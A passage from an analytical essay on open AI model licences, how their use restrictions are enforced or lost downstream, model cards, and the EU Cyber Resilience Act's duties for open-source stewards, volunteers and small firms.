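| Who has the model | If copyright protects the weights | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who clicked to accept the terms before downloading | Bound by contract, and may infringe copyright by copying outside the terms | Bound by contract only |
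| Someone who got a copy from another user and saw no terms | May infringe copyright by copying outside the terms | Probably not bound |

In contract law, American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, unless the user knew about them or should have noticed them. Chae and colleagues argue that many acceptable-use policies fail this test because the model's page never mentions them. Their examples are cases about software and shopping websites, and a court might be less lenient with professional developers than with shoppers. A model's developer can avoid the problem by making people accept the terms before they download, as Meta does for Llama, but this doesn't cover copies that others upload elsewhere.

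A harmful use is also much harder to detect than a missing copyright notice. A person who runs a model at home to write fraudulent e-mails publishes neither the model nor the prompts. The model's author has little reason to look, because the fraud hurts somebody else. Jacobsen sued to protect his own project and the Conservancy sued to obtain source code, but a company that sued over a fraudster's e-mails would gain mainly bad publicity about its own model.

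The money points the same way. Suppose that a lawsuit costs $250,000 and that the hobbyist who broke the licence owns $50,000. Even if the author were certain to win and collected everything, the suit would lose:

$250,000 − $50,000 = $200,000

Record companies accepted that loss when they sued people who shared music online, because they wanted to make an example of them and defend their sales. A company that gives its weights away has less reason to, since it usually wants as many people as possible to build on them, and suits against hobbyists would put people off.

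An author can also waive a restriction. In November 2024, after the allegations of Chinese military use mentioned earlier, Meta said that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama despite its ban on military purposes. Meta was entitled to make that exception, but its ability to do so is a reason not to rely on a private licence for rules meant to protect the public.

### Terms that disappear along the way

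A restriction is unlikely to influence people who never see it. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences through 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, and into 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5 per cent of cases where a model passed into an application, the application's developers removed restrictive clauses by releasing the result under a permissive licence.

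A developer cannot legally give away rights that the original author kept, so relicensing does not cancel a valid restriction. In practice, though, it hides the restriction from later users, who would have a good argument that they never agreed to it. The study measured mismatched licences and did not look for harmful uses. Many of the developers probably chose the licence they normally put on their code without thinking about the model inside.

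Something similar happens when people modify models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) followed families of models on Hugging Face and found that when a derivative's licence differed from its parent's, the change tended to be from a restrictive licence to a more open one. Gemma, Llama and OpenRAIL-type licences were mostly on the restrictive, parent side of these changes. Because derivatives make up much of the platform, many users first encounter a model under terms that its original developer did not choose.

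Software could fix much of this. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that encodes almost 200 licence clauses and could resolve 86.4 per cent of the licence conflicts in applications. If Hugging Face ran a similar check whenever someone uploaded a derivative with a declared parent, honest uploaders would keep the right licence with little effort, though someone who wanted to evade the terms could leave the parent out.

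### Model cards

A model's licence sets out what people may do with it, while the model card on its page usually describes its purpose, performance and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the card format in 2019, and Hugging Face later built it into its site. A card imposes no duty on anybody, but it matters here because a downstream developer may have no other information about how the upstream developer tested the model.

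Chae and colleagues found model cards for 498 of the 500 popular models they studied, but only 376 models had fields specifically about safety. Many of those fields contained general warnings, such as that the model might produce harmful content, but no details of what anyone had tested or how the model had failed. Cards for widely downloaded models were no more thorough than the rest, so a startup cannot assume that a popular model is well documented.

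These counts are a rough guide to quality, because the researchers searched the cards for words associated with particular risks, and a card can contain such a word without reporting any tests. They propose a "safety card" that would list the models a model was derived from, describe its safety training and record how it behaved when people tried to misuse it. They also propose rewriting the Apache licence for AI models and attaching an acceptable-use policy.

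Developers write their own safety cards and may leave out bad results. Chae and colleagues accept this, and suggest outside audits and checks by the platforms. The card they propose would be most useful to someone who wants to comply. For example, the security startup could learn from it that fine-tuning tends to weaken a particular model's refusals, and test for that.

### What licences do to the four actors

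The startup has good reasons to read a licence. Its clients' lawyers may ask which components the tool contains, and an investor or buyer probably will too. DLA Piper (2026) urges companies to check that using open-source components does not oblige them to disclose their own code, and offers to look for such problems before a deal. A startup that had ignored Meta's terms could lose a sale even if Meta never went to court.

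However, those lawyers are mainly protecting their client's money, so they will look for a duty to publish source code or a ban on commercial use, and may not ask whether a criminal could buy the same tool. The startup can also avoid use restrictions by building on a Qwen model under the Apache licence, which mainly requires it to keep the notices and mark the files it changed. Use restrictions therefore mainly influence companies that want a particular restricted model and can't easily choose another.

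The hobbyist has no clients, investors or lawyers. Meta's policy for its later Llama models forbids removing the models' safety measures, so a hobbyist who strips out the refusals is clearly breaking it. Meta can end the hobbyist's licence, but the file will keep working, and the hobbyist can upload the modified model under any licence or none.

The university laboratory is more likely to write a licence than to break one. It could forbid people to design toxins with its protein model and require them to accept the terms before downloading it. Most biologists would comply, but most of them had no wish to design toxins in the first place. The university's lawyers would be unlikely to pursue a stranger abroad over a model that earns no money. Requiring acceptance could still help if the laboratory also asked for a name, since it would then have a record of who downloaded the model.

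### Hosts and corporate buyers

Supporters of use restrictions can answer that the restrictions are useful even if authors never sue. Chae and colleagues argue that they also set expectations, encourage users to report abuse, and give platforms a reason to remove a model. They propose requiring people to acknowledge the safety information before downloading, and having platforms display well-documented models more prominently.

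Copyright law already gives authors an easy way to press a host to remove a file. Under a 1998 US law, an author can notify the host that the file infringes copyright, and the host is protected from liability for it if it removes the file promptly. An uploader who objects has to give a name and address and accept a court's jurisdiction, which a pseudonymous hobbyist will seldom want to do. In March 2023, after someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model, Meta used such a notice to get GitHub to take down a program for downloading them, but copies of the weights continued to circulate.

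In that case, Meta objected to unauthorised copying, not to a harmful use. Hugging Face came closer to enforcing a use restriction when it removed the Xi Jinping singing models, partly on the basis of a licence. Gorwa and Veale found that the platform at first redacted its record of the takedown request. After their research was reported in the press, the platform released part of the request and said that it came from the rights holder. If so, an author got a platform to act without a lawsuit, but this suppressed mockery of a head of state.

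Hosts can already remove a model under their own terms of service, so they don't depend on the author's licence. A licence mainly helps by letting someone with a recognised interest make a specific complaint, which is easier for a host to act on than a stranger's view that a model is dangerous. This is useful when the author is willing to complain, but many models have permissive licences, which leave the author with no breach to complain about.

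The benefit is probably greatest among corporate buyers. A bank or hospital that refuses models distributed in breach of their licences gives suppliers a reason to keep the terms attached. But these customers are the least likely to use a model for fraud or fake nude pictures, and people who want one for those purposes don't check whether it complies with its licence. Chae and colleagues leave to future research whether their combination of cards, policies and licences would reduce misuse.

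The Vizio case could eventually help people harmed by a model's misuse to enforce the use restrictions in its licence. If customers can enforce the GPL because it was meant to benefit them, a woman whose face appears in a fake nude picture might argue that a licence's ban on such pictures was meant to benefit her. Licence authors could strengthen that argument by stating in the licence that the people harmed may sue. She would have a stronger reason to sue than the licence's author, but she would still have to find out who made the picture and which model they used.

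## Open-source security law: can volunteers and small firms carry duties?

Most open-source licences disclaim responsibility for security flaws, and companies that build products on free software often don't check it for flaws themselves. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) addresses this gap with security rules for most software and connected devices sold in the EU. The Act is the closest test so far of placing safety duties on people like the volunteer who maintains a library for running AI models, because legislators had to decide what such maintainers owe the companies that use their software.

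### From the 2022 draft to the final Act

The European Commission proposed the law in September 2022. The draft exempted open-source software only if its developers supplied it outside a commercial activity, and even charging for technical support could count as commercial. The Python Software Foundation, the charity behind the Python programming language, warned it might become liable for any product containing Python code, although it earned nothing from those products. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, feared it would have to certify its software as if it were a manufacturer. According to *Cyber Resilience Act*, Fermigier's (2026) review for the French site LinuxFr.org, the main dispute was over the meaning of "commercial activity".

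The final Act covers open-source software only if its maker monetises it. Regular releases do not make a project commercial, nor does receiving money or code from companies that use it. People who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties. ORC WG's *Open source projects* (2025), a draft guide from a working group backed by Eclipse, concludes that individuals are also outside the Act if they take money for their own project without intending to make a profit.

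Donations can still cause difficulty if they exceed the cost of developing and providing the software. Suppose the library costs $20,000 a year to run. A maintainer who receives $15,000 in donations is clearly outside the Act. One who receives $80,000 is probably outside it too if a salary for their own time counts as a cost, but the Act does not specify whether it does.

### Open-source software stewards

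The Cyber Resilience Act created a category called the "open-source software steward" because exempting everyone who earns no profit would have left out the foundations behind software that much of the economy uses. A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* names the Apache Software Foundation as a very probable example. Companies can also be stewards if they support a project without directly commercialising it, as Rybczynska (2025) explains in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*. A volunteer cannot be a steward, because a steward has to be a legal person such as a company or charity.

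| Duty | Company selling a product | Steward | Unpaid individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks and design the product securely | Yes | No | No |
| Have a policy for handling security flaws | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report flaws that attackers are exploiting | Yes | Only if involved in development | No, but may report voluntarily |
| Provide security updates | Usually for at least five years | No | No |
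| Maximum fine | €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None | None |

Authorities can ask to see a steward's policy and require the steward to correct failures, but they cannot fine it. This makes enforcement weak, although a foundation that ignored the authorities could lose the trust of the companies that fund it.

The Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that supports Linux and many other projects, has arranged for its own legal entities to act as stewards and file the reports. LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects* lists the tasks left to a project's maintainers. They record whether the software is intended for commercial use, add a short notice to the project's security page, and tell the steward at once if attackers are exploiting a flaw. They should do this "while you fix the problem, never instead of fixing it". The paperwork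 would take most volunteers perhaps an hour.

It is less clear whether one company can be both a manufacturer and a steward. Fermigier points out that the English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which seems to rule this out, while the French text excludes only the manufacturer of the software in question. The Commission's non-binding guidance is more permissive than either version and lets a company be the manufacturer of a paid edition and the steward of the free edition of the same program.

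### Companies that use free components

The Act puts most of the work on the companies that sell products. They must check the open-source components they use, for example by looking at a component's update history, searching public databases of known flaws or running their own tests. A company that finds a flaw must tell the component's maintainer, deal with the flaw in its own product and share any fix it has written.

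Many companies are not ready to do this. *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey of 843 people in January 2026, about 200 of whom answered for manufacturers. About half of the manufacturers waited for the original project to fix flaws, and only 34 per cent regularly assessed the security of their open-source components. A fifth had decided not to contribute security fixes in future, although the Act will require them to share any they write. The Linux Foundation has an interest in these results because it wants companies to support projects like its own.

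Companies also waste effort when each checks the same library separately. If 1,000 companies each spent 20 hours on it, the total would be 20,000 hours, while a single thorough review might take 200. The Act lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes in which anyone, including a company that uses the library, could pay for one assessment that everyone can rely on. According to Fermigier, no such programme existed as of September.

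### The first months of reporting

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report later, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Linux Foundation is treating the September date as binding on stewards too, although the Act brought forward only the article addressed to manufacturers.

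The early evidence is mostly about the reporting system. Fermigier found that companies had to type each report by hand into about 20 fields and could not attach files or submit reports automatically. That is tolerable for a startup with one product, but slow for a company handling several attacks at once. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, does not seem to have published how many reports it has received, and its first report on trends is not due until September 2028. Nobody outside the authorities can yet tell whether the reports lead to faster repairs.

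### Whether duties make volunteers quit

Lawson's survey also asked 109 non-commercial developers how they would respond to the Act. Fifty-eight per cent said they would keep contributing as usual, and many of the others were hesitant or undecided. Sixty-one per cent did not know whether the Act affected them, and another 13 per cent thought it covered their contributions. Fifty-nine per cent said clear information would reassure them. Much of the worry therefore seems to come from confusion about the law rather than from what it requires of volunteers.

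The Commission has since tried to clear up this confusion with guidance. It published a draft in March (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026) and the final version, with 67 practical examples, in July (European Commission, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

These answers are predictions, and no study seems to have measured how many people have left because of the Act. It would be hard to separate fear of regulation from other reasons for leaving, such as tiredness, lack of pay and rude users. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers, about 60 per cent of maintainers had quit a project or considered quitting before the Act applied to anyone.

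The xz affair is a better reason not to pressure volunteers. Lasse Collin maintained xz, a compression program that many Linux systems use, largely alone and unpaid. In 2022 several accounts, probably false identities, complained that updates were too slow and urged him to accept help. A contributor using the name Jia Tan gradually gained control of releases and in early 2024 added a hidden way into computers running the software. A Microsoft engineer discovered it by chance in March, before most systems had installed the affected versions. A law that threatened Collin with a fine for slow repairs would have made a stranger's offer of help even harder to refuse.

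The duties fall largely on whoever earns money from the work, as the Act's defenders say, but volunteers still take on some of the work, because companies that look harder for flaws will send them more reports. Lawson found that published vulnerabilities in 14,204 open-source projects rose by 394 per cent in a year. Broader counting and automated scanning probably explain much of that increase, since reports to the American standards agency NIST rose by only about a third. Someone still has to read the extra reports, however. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports.

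The Act requires a company to share a fix only if it has written one, so a company can still report a problem to a volunteer without offering a solution. Requiring profitable companies to help fix the components they rely on would place more of the duty on those who can afford it. I think the Act is unlikely to drive many volunteers away as it stands, but fines and 24-hour deadlines for individuals probably would.

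### The removal of Russian maintainers from Linux

A foundation can also pass on duties much harsher than a steward's. On 18 October 2024, Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman removed about a dozen people, most with Russian e-mail addresses, from the official list of Linux maintainers. The note with the change cited only "various compliance requirements" and said they could return if they provided sufficient documentation. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the removals.

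A few days later, another kernel developer, James Bottomley, explained that the reason was American sanctions. People could not be maintainers if their employer was on the US Treasury's sanctions list or was controlled by a company on it.

An American sanctions order has little direct force over a programmer in Moscow. But the Linux Foundation, which employs Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman, is an American organisation and could face heavy penalties for dealing with a listed company. One short patch ended the programmers' official role, without anyone having to find them or take them to court. They could still copy and change Linux under its licence, but they had lost their standing in a project some had worked on for years.

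Some of them had worked on Linux for their employers, so not all of them were strictly volunteers. The same method would work on unpaid maintainers, because they also value their position in the project. It would have little effect on a pseudonymous hobbyist, who has no such position to lose.

The foundation acted because sanctions law threatened it directly, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act sets no fines for stewards. Sanctions are also simpler to apply than a safety duty, because a lawyer can check an employer's name against a list, and there is no such list of dangerous code. The removals were still badly handled, because the maintainers got no clear public explanation at first and had no independent body to appeal to. Any safety law that works through foundations should require a prompt, clear public explanation and a right to independent appeal.

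### Stewards for AI libraries and shared models

Some AI libraries already have a likely steward. PyTorch, which developers use to train models, and vLLM, which runs them, both belong to a foundation within the Linux Foundation. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to security flaws in these libraries as it does in other software. For example, some older model files can run hidden code on the computer of anyone who loads them, and a flaw in the library may allow that code to run.

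Legislators could extend the steward's role from security to AI safety without asking much more of it. The steward would publish a policy for handling safety reports, provide a contact for researchers, and warn the authorities if it learned that someone was using a flaw in the library to cause serious harm. It should not have to monitor how strangers use the library. Volunteers would pass on reports and repair the code, much as they do now. A library without a foundation would have no steward until an organisation agreed to support it.

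The steward role suits shared models less well than software libraries. Most people who use a library want its security fixes and will install them. People who downloaded a model because it doesn't refuse requests will not replace it with one that does, so a steward who released a corrected version would achieve almost nothing. Many altered models also come from individuals, who cannot be stewards. Hugging Face could not reasonably be called the steward of everything it hosts. The Act counts hosting as one kind of support, but a steward must also play a main role in keeping the software viable, which Hugging Face does for very few of its three million repositories.

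A university could be a good steward for its laboratory's protein-design model. Researchers and students leave when a grant ends, but the university will still have staff who can receive a warning years later. It could maintain the safety policy and a contact address, and alert known users if someone found that the model could design a dangerous toxin. It could not recall the weights once they were published, so the model would still need a check before publication.

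### Compliance costs and reliefs for small firms

The twelve-person security startup earns money from its product, so it cannot use the volunteers' exemption. If clients install its tool on their own computers, the startup is a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. It must assess the security risks, list the tool's components, and normally provide free security updates for at least five years. If it offers the tool only as a web service, most of these duties probably do not apply because, according to Fermigier, the Act leaves web services out.

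The best cost figures concern private forks, which are altered copies of free software that a company maintains for itself. In an earlier Linux Foundation survey that Lawson cites, organisations with fewer than 250 employees kept an average of seven forks and spent 21 hours on each one for every release of their product. At $50 an hour, that comes to:

7 × 21 × $50 = $7,350 per release

With four releases a year, this takes 588 hours, or about a third of a full-time job. A firm can avoid much of this work by sending its fixes to the original project, so it no longer needs a separate copy. The startup may have fewer forks than this average, which includes companies many times its size. It would also do some of this work without the Act.

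Of 54 small and medium-sized manufacturers in the 2026 survey, 47 per cent expected to raise prices to cover compliance, compared with 40 per cent of manufacturers overall. The sample is too small for this difference to show much. Among manufacturers that had decided on their prices, the average expected increase was 4 per cent. The manufacturers made these forecasts almost two years before most of the duties apply.

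The European Union gave small firms some relief in the Cyber Resilience Act. They can use a simpler form for their technical documentation, should pay lower assessment fees, and face no fine for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. The AI Act also offers simpler paperwork, along with free access to regulatory sandboxes, where a company can test a product under an authority's supervision. It is much more lenient than the Cyber Resilience Act on fines. Suppose that the startup has a turnover of €2 million and commits a serious breach of each law:

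| Law | Fixed limit | Share of turnover | Maximum fine for the startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for most breaches | €15 million | 3 per cent, or €60,000 | €60,000, the lower figure |
| Cyber Resilience Act | €15 million | 2.5 per cent, or €50,000 | €15 million, the higher figure |

An authority must consider a company's size, so a €15 million fine is very unlikely. But the founders cannot rule out a fine large enough to close the company. Legislators could remove that fear by copying the AI Act's rule.

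High-risk AI systems cost much more to bring into compliance. In a 2021 study for the Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with no quality-management system (documented procedures for design, testing and correction) would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. That is 10 to 17 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in €2 million a year. The security tool probably avoids this cost because it is not high-risk, but a startup of the same size that sold software for choosing job applicants would face it. The estimate predates the final Act and its simpler rules for small firms, so the actual cost may be lower.

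### Customers, insurers, investors and public buyers

The startup will face some of these demands before any regulator contacts it. Large American customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor describes how the company protects its clients' data. The audit can cost tens of thousands of dollars, but without it the startup may lose a contract worth far more, and few regulators can impose a penalty that quickly.

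Insurers ask similar questions about passwords, backups and access to data before they sell cyber insurance. They are also becoming wary of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability cover. If a client's contract requires the startup to be insured, the startup could lose the sale because of such an exclusion unless it finds separate cover.

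In November 2023, more than 30 venture capital firms signed voluntary commitments to encourage responsible AI at the startups they fund, including testing products and forecasting their risks. A firm that ignores the commitments faces no penalty. An investor can still make testing a condition of funding, as a research funder can, but the startup may then choose a less demanding investor.

Public buyers can set the same condition for every supplier. The British government requires Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate, for some contracts involving sensitive information. The certificate costs a small firm a few hundred pounds, and many small British firms get limited cyber insurance with it. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, public bodies in the EU will have to take a product's compliance into account when they buy it. In 2022 the White House told US agencies to require software suppliers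 to declare that they followed secure development practices. It withdrew that requirement in January 2026 and left the decision to each agency.

Like the lawyers who check the startup's licences, these buyers mainly want to protect themselves and have little reason to ask who else buys the tool. A government department could easily require the startup to show how it checks that every client has permission to test the network. A startup that already keeps records of these checks could answer in an afternoon.
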